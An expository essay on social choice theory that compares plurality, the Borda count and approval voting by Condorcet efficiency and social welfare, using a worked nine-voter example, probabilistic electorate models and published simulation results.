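# Condorcet Efficiency and Social Welfare as Criteria for Judging Voting Rules, and When Plurality Beats Borda

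## Two criteria applied to one election

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a group's ballots into a winner. With two candidates, the obvious choice is the one whom more than half the voters support. With three or more, familiar rules can elect different candidates from the same electorate. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, compares rules by several criteria. Condorcet efficiency is how often a rule elects the candidate who would win every head-to-head contest, among elections that have such a candidate. Social welfare is the total benefit that the rule's winners bring to the voters. A rule can do well on one of these criteria and badly on the other. The main case here is plurality, the ordinary rule under which each voter names one candidate. It is usually compared with the Borda count and approval voting.

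In 1770, according to Weber's *Approval Voting*, Jean-Charles de Borda objected to the general opinion that the candidate with the most votes is the one the electors want. Borda thought this was safe to assume only when there are two candidates. When there are more, candidates with similar positions can split a majority's votes and let in someone most voters oppose. Borda proposed that voters rank all the candidates and that candidates receive points by rank. The Marquis de Condorcet preferred to compare the candidates two at a time by majority vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Ramon Llull had already proposed majority voting by pairs in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus had proposed a variant of Borda's points. Scholars still disagree about which method is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists Mathias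 Risse and Steven Brams among the defenders of Condorcet's choice, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among the defenders of Borda's.

### Rankings, utilities and three rules

A ranking is a voter's order of the candidates from best to worst, here without ties. A utility is a number for how much a voter benefits if a given candidate wins. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) states the usual link between the two: a voter ranks one candidate above another exactly when the first candidate's victory would bring that voter more utility. A voter's utilities therefore determine their ranking, but different utilities can produce the same ranking. For example, a voter with utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for three candidates has the same ranking as a voter with 10, 1 and 0, although they feel very differently about the middle candidate. Preference intensity is how much more a voter values one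 candidate than another, which a ranking does not show.

Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. With *k* candidates, the points run from *k* − 1 down to 0. Both are scoring rules, which give fixed points for each rank on a ballot and elect the candidate with the most points. Plurality's points for three candidates are 1, 0 and 0.

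Approval voting lets each voter name as many candidates as they like, and the candidate named most often wins. It is not a scoring rule as just defined, because the voter decides how many candidates receive a point. Weber says he arrived at the idea as a graduate student at Cornell, after two elections in which the candidates he supported lost. In the 1970 race for a New York seat in the US Senate, two nominees split the liberal vote and a Conservative won with 39 percent. The next year, the Democratic nominee for mayor of Ithaca beat the Republican by 29.1 percent to 28.9, while three independents took the rest. Under approval voting, a liberal New Yorker could have voted for both liberal nominees.

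### The nine-voter election

Suppose nine voters must choose among candidates A, B and C, with these rankings:

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | A | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If everyone votes for their favourite under plurality, A wins with 4 votes to B's 3 and C's 2.

Five voters rank B above A (the three who like B best and the two who like C best), and four rank A above B. Seven voters rank B above C, and two rank C above B. B is therefore the Condorcet winner, the candidate whom a majority prefers to each other candidate in a head-to-head comparison. A also beats C by 7 to 2 and loses to B by only one vote.

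(There may be no Condorcet winner at all. If a third of the voters rank three candidates X, Y, Z, another third Y, Z, X, and the rest Z, X, Y, then two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Everybody loses to somebody.)

The Borda scores of the nine-voter election are:

- A: 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 11
- B: 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 12
- C: 4 × 0 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4

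So the Borda count also elects B, narrowly. We can get the same scores by adding up the votes each candidate receives in the head-to-head contests. B has 5 against A and 7 against C, for a total of 12; A has 4 and 7, for 11; C has 2 and 2, for 4. Condorcet and Borda therefore start from the same pairwise figures, but Condorcet counts the contests a candidate wins, while Borda adds up the votes, so a wide win adds more to a candidate's Borda score than a narrow one.

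That is enough to make Borda and Condorcet disagree in other elections, so their agreement in the nine-voter election depends on the particular rankings there. The encyclopedia's entry on voting methods has an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which one candidate beats each of the others, by 13 to 8, 11 to 10 and 14 to 7. A different candidate has the highest Borda score, 44 points to the first candidate's 38, partly because all 21 voters prefer that candidate to the one with the fewest points. Plurality elects a third candidate, whom 13 of the 21 voters rank last.

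### The same rankings with utilities added

The example does not yet specify how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. We can give every voter a utility of 10 for their favourite and 0 for the candidate they rank last. That leaves each voter's utility for the middle candidate, which can be set in many ways. Here are two.

In the *uneven version*, the four voters who rank A, B, C and the two who rank C, B, A value B at 1. The three who rank B, A, C value A at 9, almost as much as their favourite. In the *even version*, every voter values their second choice at 5.

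| Voters | Ranking | Uneven version: utility of A, B, C | Even version: utility of A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A, B, C | 10, 1, 0 | 10, 5, 0 |
| 3 | B, A, C | 9, 10, 0 | 5, 10, 0 |
| 2 | C, B, A | 0, 1, 10 | 0, 5, 10 |
| Total for all nine | | 67, 36, 20 | 55, 60, 20 |

The utilitarian winner is the candidate with the highest sum of voters' utilities. In the uneven version, this is A, whom plurality elects, and B's total is little more than half of A's. In the even version, it is B, whom the Borda count elects. Every voter ranks the candidates the same way in both versions, so B is the Condorcet winner in both.

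If A takes office instead of B in the uneven version, the five voters who prefer B lose 1 unit each and the four who prefer A gain 9 each, for a net gain of 31. In the even version, the same five lose 5 each and the same four gain 5 each, for a net loss of 5. B wins the head-to-head vote 5 to 4 in both versions, because the vote counts only which candidate each voter prefers.

The even version favors the Borda count because it places the middle candidate exactly halfway between best and worst, which makes each voter's utilities five times the Borda points on their ballot. The utility totals (55, 60, 20) are therefore five times the Borda scores (11, 12, 4). Plurality would have the same advantage if every voter thought the middle candidate as worthless as the last one, because the totals would then be 40, 30 and 20, ten times the plurality counts.

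Between those extremes there is a tipping point. Write *x*, *y* and *z* for the middle utility in the groups of four, three and two voters. A's total is 40 + 3*y* and B's is 30 + 4*x* + 2*z*, so A is ahead of B whenever

10 + 3*y* > 4*x* + 2*z*.

If all nine voters give their second choice the same utility *m*, the condition becomes *m* < 10/3. In this election, plurality therefore elects the utilitarian winner when voters value their second choice less than a third as much as their first, and Borda does when they value it more than that. Uneven intensities can move the result well past this threshold. In the uneven version, A has a large lead partly because the voters who rank A second like A a great deal, while those who rank B second hardly care for B.

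The welfare criterion needs a common scale for voters' utilities, and the totals in the table assume that one voter's 10 is worth as much as another's. If the two supporters of C had four times as much at stake as everyone else, C's total in the uneven version would be 80 and C would be the utilitarian winner, though no voter's ranking would change. The encyclopedia's entry on social choice quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", which would make the totals in the table meaningless too.

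### Sincere votes

The counts above are based on the assumption that voters are sincere, meaning that their ballots report their true preferences. A sincere voter names their favourite under plurality and submits their real ranking under the Borda count. Sincerity is harder to define under approval voting, because a ranking does not determine how many candidates the voter should approve.

Weber's answer starts from a voter who knows nothing about how the others will vote and so treats every possible near-tie as equally likely. Such a voter does best by approving every candidate who is better than the average of the field. Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, uses the same rule for sincere voters but notes that the usual definition is looser. It counts an approval ballot as sincere if it has no "holes", meaning the voter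 does not skip a candidate while approving someone they like less.

The two definitions can lead to different winners. In the uneven version, the four voters who rank A first have an average utility of (10 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 3.7, so they approve A alone. The three who rank B first have an average of about 6.3 and approve both B and A. The two who rank C first approve C alone. A, the utilitarian winner, wins with 7 approvals to B's 3 and C's 2. If everyone instead approves their top two, the ballots still have no holes, so they are also sincere in the looser sense, but B wins with 9 approvals to A's 7 and C's 2.

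In the even version, each voter's average utility is exactly 5, the same as the middle candidate's utility. If the averaging rule requires a candidate to exceed the average, everyone approves only their favorite. Approval voting then gives the same result as plurality, with A winning by 4 to 3 to 2, and the utilitarian winner loses. If every middle utility were 5.1, everyone would approve two candidates and B would win with 9 approvals. Any claim about how approval voting performs on welfare therefore depends on an assumption about how much utility voters require before they approve a candidate.

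### Strategic votes

A strategic vote is a ballot chosen for its expected effect on the result. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, give the standard example of a minor party's supporter who votes for the major party closer to their views. They also cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that every non-trivial voting rule is sometimes open to strategic voting.

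In the nine-voter election, C's two supporters can gain by voting strategically under plurality. C will lose, and they prefer B to A. If both vote for B, B wins by 5 to 4, but if only one does, A and B tie at 4 each. Under the Borda count, A's supporters can gain by voting strategically. If two of the four report the ranking A, C, B, then B's score falls from 12 to 10 and A wins with 11.

A Borda voter may even give points to the candidate they like least. Weber gives the example of a voter with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 who believes that, if the election is nearly tied, the chance is 0.7 that the tie is between the first and second choices, 0.2 that it is between the first and last, and 0.1 that it is between the second and last. The expected value of supporting a candidate is the voter's gain or loss in each of those near-ties, weighted by its probability. For the second choice, this is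 0.7 × (5 − 10) + 0.1 × (5 − 0) = −3.0. For the last choice, it is 0.2 × (0 − 10) + 0.1 × (0 − 5) = −2.5. Supporting either candidate hurts the voter, but supporting the second choice hurts more, so the voter gives 2 points to the favourite, 1 to the last choice and 0 to the second choice.

Strategic voting can help or harm the electorate as a whole, again depending on the utilities. When C's supporters switch to B under plurality, total utility rises from 55 to 60 in the even version and drops from 67 to 36 in the uneven one. When A's supporters demote B under the Borda count, the winner changes from B to A, so total utility drops from 60 to 55 in the even version and rises from 36 to 67 in the uneven one.

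### When does plurality come out ahead?

A rule that uses only sincere rankings must elect the same candidate in the uneven and even versions, because the ballots are identical. It must therefore miss the utilitarian winner in at least one of them. So one invented election can show that plurality can beat the Borda count on welfare, but not how often it does. The frequency depends on voters' utilities across many elections and on whether voters report their rankings honestly.

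In the uneven version, plurality yields 31 more units of utility than Borda by electing someone other than the candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. Ianovski and colleagues report that Bassi found the same pattern in a laboratory experiment with human voters, where plurality did better than both Borda and approval voting on welfare but worse on Condorcet efficiency. In many simulations, however, Borda does better than plurality on welfare. Armstrong and Mattei review a line of work, much of it with randomly drawn utilities, in which Borda is best or close to best on total utility. In the simulations that Ianovski and colleagues ran themselves, plurality was consistently the worst rule for welfare.

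## How Condorcet efficiency is measured

In the nine-voter election, plurality misses the Condorcet winner and the Borda count elects that candidate. Condorcet efficiency measures how often a rule succeeds over many elections. It is a conditional probability:

P(the rule elects the Condorcet winner | a Condorcet winner exists).

This equals the probability that there is a Condorcet winner whom the rule elects, divided by the probability that there is a Condorcet winner at all. To estimate it by simulation, a researcher

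1. draws a ranking for every voter from some model of the electorate;
2. compares the candidates two at a time by majority vote, and discards the election if nobody beats all the others;
3. applies the voting rule to the rankings;
4. repeats this many times, and divides the number of elections in which the rule chose the Condorcet winner by the number kept.

No utilities enter at any step, so the even and uneven versions of the nine-voter election count as the same election.

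The share of elections that step 2 discards depends on the model. With three candidates and many voters, it discards 6 to 9 percent under the two standard models below. With five candidates, it discards about a quarter under one of them. A rule still has to elect somebody in those elections, but its choice doesn't affect its score. This matters because the rules disagree most when there is no Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) compares five rules on a large collection of real rankings. Nearly every pair of rules picks the same winner less often in elections without a Condorcet winner than in all elections, by 27 to 48 percentage points.

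The measure also counts every failure to elect the Condorcet winner equally. In the nine-voter election, plurality elects a candidate who loses only to B, and by a single vote, but this counts the same as electing a candidate who loses to every other candidate.

### Two models of the electorate

Under impartial culture, each voter independently draws one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. With three candidates there are six rankings, so each has probability 1/6.

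Impartial anonymous culture assumes that all ways of dividing the voters among the six rankings are equally likely, where divisions are distinguished only by how many voters have each ranking. Nine voters can divide in 2,002 ways, and in six of them all nine have the same ranking, so the probability of unanimity is 6/2,002, or about 0.3 percent. Under impartial culture it is about 1 in 1.7 million, because the other eight voters must each draw the same ranking as the first.

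The anonymous model makes voters more alike than impartial culture does, as an example with two voters shows. Under the anonymous model, they can divide among the rankings in 21 equally likely ways, 6 of them unanimous, so they agree with probability 6/21, or 2/7. Under impartial culture they agree with probability 1/6. The same two probabilities hold for any pair of voters in a larger electorate. In effect, the anonymous model chooses the popularity of each ranking at random, then draws every voter's ranking from that common distribution.

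The difference grows with the electorate. Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker point out in *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?* that under impartial culture the probability concentrates around the point where each ranking has exactly a sixth of the voters. With a million voters, a typical head-to-head margin is about a thousand votes, or a tenth of a percent. Impartial culture therefore models very large electorates as almost perfectly tied. Under the anonymous model, lopsided results remain common however many people vote.

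A third approach uses spatial models, in which voters and candidates are points on one or more political dimensions and each voter ranks the candidates by distance. Samuel Merrill used these models to estimate Condorcet efficiency in the 1980s, and his simulations also measured welfare.

### Three candidates, many voters

For very large electorates, mathematicians can often replace simulation with an exact calculation. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, explain the method for the anonymous model. With three candidates there are six possible rankings, and the shares of voters with each ranking add up to 1, so every possible electorate is a point in a five-dimensional solid. Conditions such as "A beats B" or "A wins under plurality" cut the solid with planes, and probabilities become ratios of volumes. The whole solid has volume 1/120, and the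 part in which A is the Condorcet winner has volume 1/384. The same volume applies to each of the three candidates, so a Condorcet winner exists with probability 3 × 120/384 = 15/16.

*The Significant Impact of Abstentions on Election Outcomes* (Gehrlein and Lepelley, 2018) lists the efficiencies of three scoring rules under both models. One of them, negative plurality, elects the candidate whom the fewest voters rank last. With three candidates, this is the same as having each voter give one point to each of their top two.

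| Three candidates, many sincere voters | Impartial culture | Impartial anonymous culture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condorcet winner exists | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Efficiency of the Borda count | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Efficiency of plurality | 75.7% | 88.1% |
| Efficiency of negative plurality | 75.7% | 63.0% |

Borda is ahead in both columns, but its lead over plurality is 14 points in one and 3 in the other. So "how much worse is plurality?" has no answer until we say how alike the voters are. (Strategic voting can lower these figures.)

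Why do plurality and negative plurality tie under impartial culture? Suppose a scoring rule gives 1 point for a first place, *s* for a second and 0 for a last. Gehrlein and Lepelley's calculation for a large electorate depends on the correlation between a candidate's head-to-head margin over a rival and the same candidate's lead over that rival in points. With full turnout, this correlation is

√(2 / (3 × (1 − *s*(1 − *s*)))).

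It is about 0.94 for Borda (*s* = 1/2) and about 0.82 for both plurality (*s* = 0) and negative plurality (*s* = 1), since swapping *s* and 1 − *s* leaves the formula unchanged. The anonymous model breaks this symmetry. If nearly everyone has the ranking A, B, C, A wins easily under plurality. Under negative plurality, A and B are almost tied because hardly anyone ranks either last, so the few dissenters decide the election.

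Average efficiencies also don't show how often the rules agree. According to Wilson and Pritchard's figures for the anonymous model, plurality and Borda both elect the Condorcet winner in 81.8 percent of elections that have one. Subtracting this from the efficiencies in the table shows that only Borda elects the Condorcet winner in 9.3 percent, only plurality does in 6.3 percent, and neither does in the remaining 2.6 percent. Even on this criterion, plurality beats Borda fairly often in individual elections.

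*Should voters be required to rank candidates in an election?* considers only elections in which plurality, negative plurality and Borda elect three different candidates. In these elections, both theory and three sets of real rankings suggest a considerable benefit from asking voters for rankings. This is a good way to learn which rule to trust when the rules conflict, but it provides little information about how often the choice of rule matters.

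### Why the lower ranks help

A candidate's Borda score always equals the sum of their head-to-head votes, as it did in the nine-voter election, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) defines it that way. With *n* voters and *k* candidates, a Condorcet winner gets more than *n*/2 votes in each of *k* − 1 contests, and so scores more than *n*(*k* − 1)/2. The average Borda score is exactly *n*(*k* − 1)/2, because each of the *n* ballots gives *k*(*k* − 1)/2 points, divided among *k* candidates.

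A Condorcet winner therefore always has an above-average Borda score and cannot finish last. In the nine-voter election, the average is 9 and B has 12.

A Condorcet winner can score above average and still lose. *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) gives an example with four candidates and an average score of 12.5, in which the Condorcet winner scores 14 and another candidate scores 15.

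Plurality gives no such guarantee, because it counts only first places. Suppose nine voters rank four candidates. A, C and D each get three first places, and all nine voters put B second. B beats each of the others by 6 to 3, but comes last under plurality because it has no first places. Under Borda, B gets 18 of the 54 points, above the average of 13.5.

### The best score for a second place

For three candidates and a very large electorate, Borda has the highest Condorcet efficiency of all scoring rules under impartial culture, but not under the anonymous model. Cervone and colleagues proved this second result, which contradicts one published in 1992. The best scoring rule under the anonymous model gives about 0.372 points for a second place, between plurality's 0 and Borda's 0.5. Its efficiency is 92.5 percent, slightly higher than Borda's 91.1 percent.

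In the nine-voter election, A has 4 + 3*s* points and B has 3 + 6*s*, so B wins whenever *s* is above 1/3. The most efficient rule also elects B, but only by about 5.23 points to 5.12.

The reason Borda falls short is quite neat. With three candidates and no ties, whenever there is a Condorcet winner the majority votes produce a full ranking, since the other two candidates must finish in some order. A scoring rule can then find the Condorcet winner in two ways: by reproducing the whole majority ranking, or by getting the top right and the other two the wrong way round. Cervone and colleagues show that Borda maximises the chance of reproducing the whole ranking, while plurality maximises the chance of getting only the top right. Their formulas give these values:

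| Impartial anonymous culture | Whole ranking right | Only the top right | Condorcet efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borda | 82.2% | 8.9% | 91.1% |
| Plurality | 56.1% | 32.0% | 88.1% |

Condorcet efficiency gives full credit for both, so the best score for a second place lies between the scores that plurality and Borda give it. If we wanted the whole majority ranking instead of just a winner, Borda would be best and plurality would be far behind.

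### Electing the candidate who loses every contest

A Condorcet loser is a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. Borda used one in his argument against plurality. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (Doi and Nakamura, 2026) retells that argument with 21 voters: eight rank A, B, C; seven rank B, C, A; and six rank C, B, A. Plurality elects A with 8 votes, although A loses to both B and C by 13 to 8. The Borda scores are 16 for A, 28 for B and 19 for C.

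The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, for the same reason that it never ranks a Condorcet winner last. A candidate who gets less than half the vote in every contest must score below average. Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1976 that Borda is the only scoring rule that never elects a Condorcet loser. How often the other rules elect one depends on how far they are from Borda. Doi and Nakamura quote earlier calculations for 101 voters in which the probability of electing a Condorcet loser, when there is one, falls from 4.7 percent for plurality to 1.3 percent at *s* = 0.2 and 0.1 percent at *s* = 0.4. It then rises to 4.5 percent for negative plurality.

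Doi and Nakamura prove that for any two different scoring rules other than Borda, there is an electorate in which the first elects the Condorcet loser and the second does not, and another in which the reverse happens. This holds for three or more candidates, however close the rules are to Borda. A rule close to Borda can therefore elect the Condorcet loser in an election where plurality does not.

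In a numerical example of their construction, ten voters rank Y, X, Z, ten rank Z, X, Y, and one ranks Y, Z, X. X loses to both Y and Z by 11 to 10. But X is second on twenty ballots, so a rule with *s* = 0.6 gives X 12 points, Y 11 and Z 10.6, and elects X, the Condorcet loser. Plurality elects Y, the Condorcet winner. In Borda's example, the rule with *s* = 0.6 elects B, while plurality elects the Condorcet loser. Rules near Borda are safer on average, but only Borda itself is safer than another scoring rule in the stronger sense.

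### More candidates

Bruns and Ichim (2021), in *Computations of volumes in five candidates elections*, extended the exact calculations to five candidates. That means 120 possible rankings and volumes in 119 dimensions, and the hardest case needed a computing cluster. Under the anonymous model, with many voters:

| Candidates | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Condorcet winner exists | 93.8% | 83.8% | 75.3% |
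| Efficiency of Borda | 91.1% | 87.1% | 85.4% |
| Efficiency of plurality | 88.1% | 74.3% | 61.4% |
| Efficiency of negative plurality | 63.0% | 55.2% | 50.9% |

Borda's lead over plurality grows from 3 points to 24 as the number of candidates increases. Plurality uses only first places, and with more candidates a first place reveals a smaller part of each voter's ranking. If we include the discarded elections, which have no Condorcet winner, plurality elects a Condorcet winner in only 46 percent of five-candidate elections.

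With five candidates, a runoff between the top two plurality candidates raises Condorcet efficiency to 83.2 percent, almost the same as single-round Borda.

### Voters who are indifferent or stay at home

Voters often have no preference between two candidates. In the studies here, tied candidates share the points for the places they occupy, so under plurality a voter with two favourites gives each half a point.

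Gehrlein and Valognes, in *Condorcet Efficiency*, extend impartial culture to three-candidate elections in which voters may be indifferent between candidates. They prove that Borda remains the most efficient scoring rule, and their numerical results suggest that every scoring rule becomes more efficient as more voters are indifferent between two candidates. When no voter has a complete ranking but some have a partial one, Borda's efficiency reaches 100 percent in the limit. If indifferent voters are forced to rank every candidate, with ties broken at random, the efficiency of every rule falls to its ordinary impartial-culture value.

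Under the anonymous model, allowing ties between two candidates again raises Borda's Condorcet efficiency, but it lowers plurality's instead of raising it. Diss, Kamwa and colleagues (2019), in *Condorcet efficiency of general weighted scoring rules under IAC*, find that plurality falls from 88.1 to 85.8 percent, while Borda rises from 91.1 to 92.0 and negative plurality from 63.0 to 72.6. The best score for a second place moves closer to Borda's, from 0.372 to 0.414.

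Abstention lowers Condorcet efficiency much more. Gehrlein and Lepelley measure how often each rule, applied only to the ballots cast, elects the Condorcet winner of the whole electorate. At 40 percent turnout, Borda's efficiency is 60.7 percent under impartial culture and 56.0 percent under the anonymous model, while plurality's is 56.3 and 54.8 percent. They note that turnout in the 2014 US elections was 36.7 percent.

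These numbers look alarming in large part because of the models' assumptions. Under impartial culture, almost every contest is close enough for random abstention to reverse the result. In a large electorate with a clear majority, random abstention would rarely change the result. The anonymous model has clear majorities, but it treats every pattern of abstention as equally likely at a given turnout, including patterns in which one candidate's supporters stay home in large numbers. Low turnout shrinks Borda's advantage under both models, because counting more of each ballot cannot make up for missing voters.

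### Real rankings

Condorcet winners are more common in some real data than in others. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 US ranked-choice elections, so discarding those two loses almost no data. Among 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, 73.6 percent had one.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* gives efficiencies for rankings from sport, music charts and comparisons of cities, with about 15 candidates in each. Of these elections, 86 percent have a Condorcet winner, and plurality and Borda both elect that candidate 88 percent of the time. Plurality does far better here than the five-candidate figures above would suggest, but many of these "voters" are very similar. In the tennis data, for example, each voter is the ranking list at a particular date, and the list changes slowly. In the most uniform datasets, every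 rule reaches 95 percent or more.

Despite the tie, plurality and Borda each do much better than the other on some data. Plurality's efficiency drops to 46 percent on the city rankings, where Condorcet winners are rare. Borda's lowest efficiency is 77 percent, on Formula 1 results, where the other rules do much better.

I would not use these figures to draw conclusions about political elections, because most of the data doesn't come from ballots. They do show that Borda's lead over plurality doesn't hold for rankings in general.

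### Where approval voters draw the line

Approval voting has no single figure in these tables because a voter's ranking does not determine their ballot. With three candidates, a voter who approves only their favourite casts a plurality ballot, and a voter who approves two casts a negative-plurality ballot. Under the anonymous model, efficiency for the same preferences is therefore 88.1 percent if everyone approves one candidate and 63.0 percent if everyone approves two.

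Under impartial culture, both extreme rules have a Condorcet efficiency of 75.7 percent. *The Condorcet Efficiency Advantage that Voter Indifference Gives to Approval Voting* cites an early finding that approval voting matches them when no voter is indifferent between candidates. When some voters are indifferent, approval voting does better than both.

When voters can rank candidates as tied, a natural assumption is that they approve every candidate who shares first place. Bruns and Ichim use this assumption for four candidates. They allow 74 rankings, most of them with ties, and treat every division of the voters among those rankings as equally likely. Approval voting then has a Condorcet efficiency of 78.6 percent. This figure is not comparable with the four-candidate figures for plurality and Borda, which come from electorates whose rankings have no ties.

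Under Weber's averaging rule, each voter's approval line depends on their utilities, so the same rankings in the nine-voter election could elect either A or the Condorcet winner B. This means that under approval voting, even Condorcet efficiency can depend on preference intensity.

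## How social welfare is measured

Researchers can calculate Condorcet efficiency from voters' rankings alone, but measuring social welfare requires each voter's utility for each candidate and a choice of measure. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, identify two main measures: how often a rule elects the best candidate, and how much of the available welfare its winners provide.

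The first is utilitarian efficiency:

(elections in which the rule elects the utilitarian winner) / (all elections).

There are no elections to discard here, because some candidate always has the highest total, apart from ties.

The second is social-utility efficiency:

(*W* − *R*) / (*M* − *R*),

where *W* is the average total utility of the rule's winners, *M* is the average total utility of the utilitarian winners, and *R* is the average total utility of a candidate picked at random. A rule that always elects the utilitarian winner scores 100 percent, and picking a winner at random scores 0. Negative scores are possible too.

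### Missing often and losing little

Suppose we hold the even version of the nine-voter election four times and the uneven version once. Plurality elects A and Borda elects B in all five elections. The table gives total utilities.

| Election | Plurality's winner | Borda's winner | Best candidate | Average candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even version (each of four) | 55 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
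| Uneven version (one) | 67 | 36 | 67 | 41 |
| Sum over all five | 287 | 276 | 307 | 221 |

Plurality elects the utilitarian winner in one of five elections and Borda in four, so their utilitarian efficiencies are 20 and 80 percent. But plurality's social-utility efficiency is (287 − 221)/(307 − 221), or 77 percent, while Borda's is (276 − 221)/(307 − 221), or 64 percent. Plurality scores higher on this measure because it loses only 5 units in each of its four misses, 20 in total, while Borda loses 31 in its one miss.

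So the two standard measures of welfare can rank the same two rules in opposite orders, before Condorcet efficiency even comes into it.

Small changes to the second measure also matter. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) describes work by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit as revisiting earlier research on social utility. Holliday and Pacuit normalise each election separately and then average the results. In our five elections, plurality gets 67 percent of the possible gain in each even election and 100 percent in the uneven one, for an average of 73 percent. Borda gets 100 percent in each even election and −19 percent in the uneven one, where B's total is below the average candidate's. This gives Borda an average of 76 percent, which puts it ahead again. The ordinary formula gives the uneven election more weight because its possible gain is larger (26 units,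 against 15), whereas averaging percentages gives every election the same weight.

Some writers instead report Bayesian regret, the average utility lost by electing someone other than the utilitarian winner. In the example, it is 4 units per election for plurality, 6.2 for Borda and 17.2 for a random winner. Social-utility efficiency equals 1 minus the ratio of a rule's regret to the regret of a random winner, so for plurality it is 1 − 4/17.2, or 77 percent. The Center for Election Science calls this measure "voter satisfaction efficiency."

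### Money and Borda points as substitutes

In a laboratory election, the experimenter can promise each participant a sum of money for each possible winner and measure welfare by adding up the payments. If the utilities in the uneven version were dollars, the group would receive $67 from electing A and $36 from electing B. The experimenter sets the participants' stakes and so doesn't have to guess them, but the result depends on the amounts chosen, and the total treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

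Researchers who have rankings but no utilities may measure welfare by Borda scores. In *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections*, for example, Vandercruyssen (1999) judges 16 procedures by their Condorcet efficiency and their "Borda efficiency". If welfare is defined as the average Borda score, the Borda count is the best rule under sincere voting by definition, since it elects the candidate with the highest score, and we learn nothing about voters from a simulation with this result. In the nine-voter election, B averages 1.33 points per voter and A averages 1.22, so B ranks higher on this measure even in the uneven version, where electing B instead of A lowers the voters' total utility by 31 units.

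Borda scores are still useful for comparing other rules with each other, or for measuring how much the Borda count loses when voters misreport their rankings. But results based on Borda scores may not hold for utilities. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) compares plurality with instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. In its two-dimensional simulations, plurality is sometimes less likely than instant runoff to elect the candidate with the lowest Borda score, but it is much more likely to elect the candidate with the lowest total utility.

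### Where the utilities come from

The simplest way to assign utilities is to generate them at random. Each voter's utility for each candidate is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. This makes every ranking equally likely, as under impartial culture. Robert Weber's papers of 1977 and 1978 introduced social-utility efficiency under the name "effectiveness", and *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"*, by endolith, transcribes the main formulas.

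With *n* voters, a candidate's total utility has mean *n*/2 and variance *n*/12. The best of several candidates leads a typical one by an amount proportional to √*n*. With three candidates and a million voters, this lead is about 244 units on a total of 500,000.

That is why the formula subtracts *R*. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* objects that the subtraction exaggerates the differences between rules. In Weber's model, however, even a random winner would get more than 99.9 percent of the best candidate's utility, so without the subtraction all the rules would score almost the same. The case for subtracting is weaker in a small election where the totals are far apart. In the five elections above, plurality's winners average 93 percent of the best candidate's total and Borda's average 91 percent, which is a useful comparison without the subtraction.

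For a large electorate and *m* candidates, Weber's effectiveness is √(3*m*)/(*m* + 1) for plurality and √(*m*/(*m* + 1)) for Borda:

| Candidates | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | 81.6% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 49.8% |
| Borda | 81.6% | 86.6% | 91.3% | 95.3% |

As the number of candidates grows, Borda's effectiveness approaches 100 percent and plurality's falls towards zero. Borda improves because a candidate's rank among many evenly spread draws nearly determines its utility. With three candidates, approval voting reaches 87.5 percent, slightly more than Borda, if voters approve everyone they rate above their own average. Borda leads in very small groups. With three voters and three candidates, endolith's transcription gives an expected total of 1.875 for Borda, 1.865 for approval voting and 1.833 for plurality. By ten voters, approval voting is just ahead of Borda.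 These results are easy to check with elsim's *Election Simulator 3000*, an open-source program, which gives 65.0 percent for plurality and 91.3 percent for Borda with five candidates.

Spatial models can supply utilities as well as rankings. Green-Armytage and colleagues draw the positions of voters and candidates from the same bell-shaped distribution and set each voter's utility for a candidate to the negative of the distance between them. Unlike Weber's independent draws, this gives neighbouring voters similar preferences. The researcher must choose the number of political dimensions and how widely the candidates are spread, and both choices can change the results considerably.

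Surveys are the third source. The American National Election Studies ask people to rate politicians on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and researchers can treat these ratings as utilities. *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures* (Merrill and Tideman, 1991) did this with the presidential election surveys from 1972 to 1984. Approval voting and a Condorcet rule elected candidates with very similar average utility, while sincere plurality did significantly worse.

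Thermometer ratings are real people's opinions of real politicians, and the respondents had no obvious reason to misreport them. But nobody knows whether one person's 80 means the same as another's.

### Rescaling each voter's utilities

Researchers often put all voters on a common scale before adding up their utilities. A common method gives each voter's favourite candidate a 1 and their last choice a 0, and keeps the relative spacing of the candidates in between. For example, ratings of 5, 3 and 2 become 1, 1/3 and 0. Multiplying these values by 10 gives the scale used in the nine-voter election.

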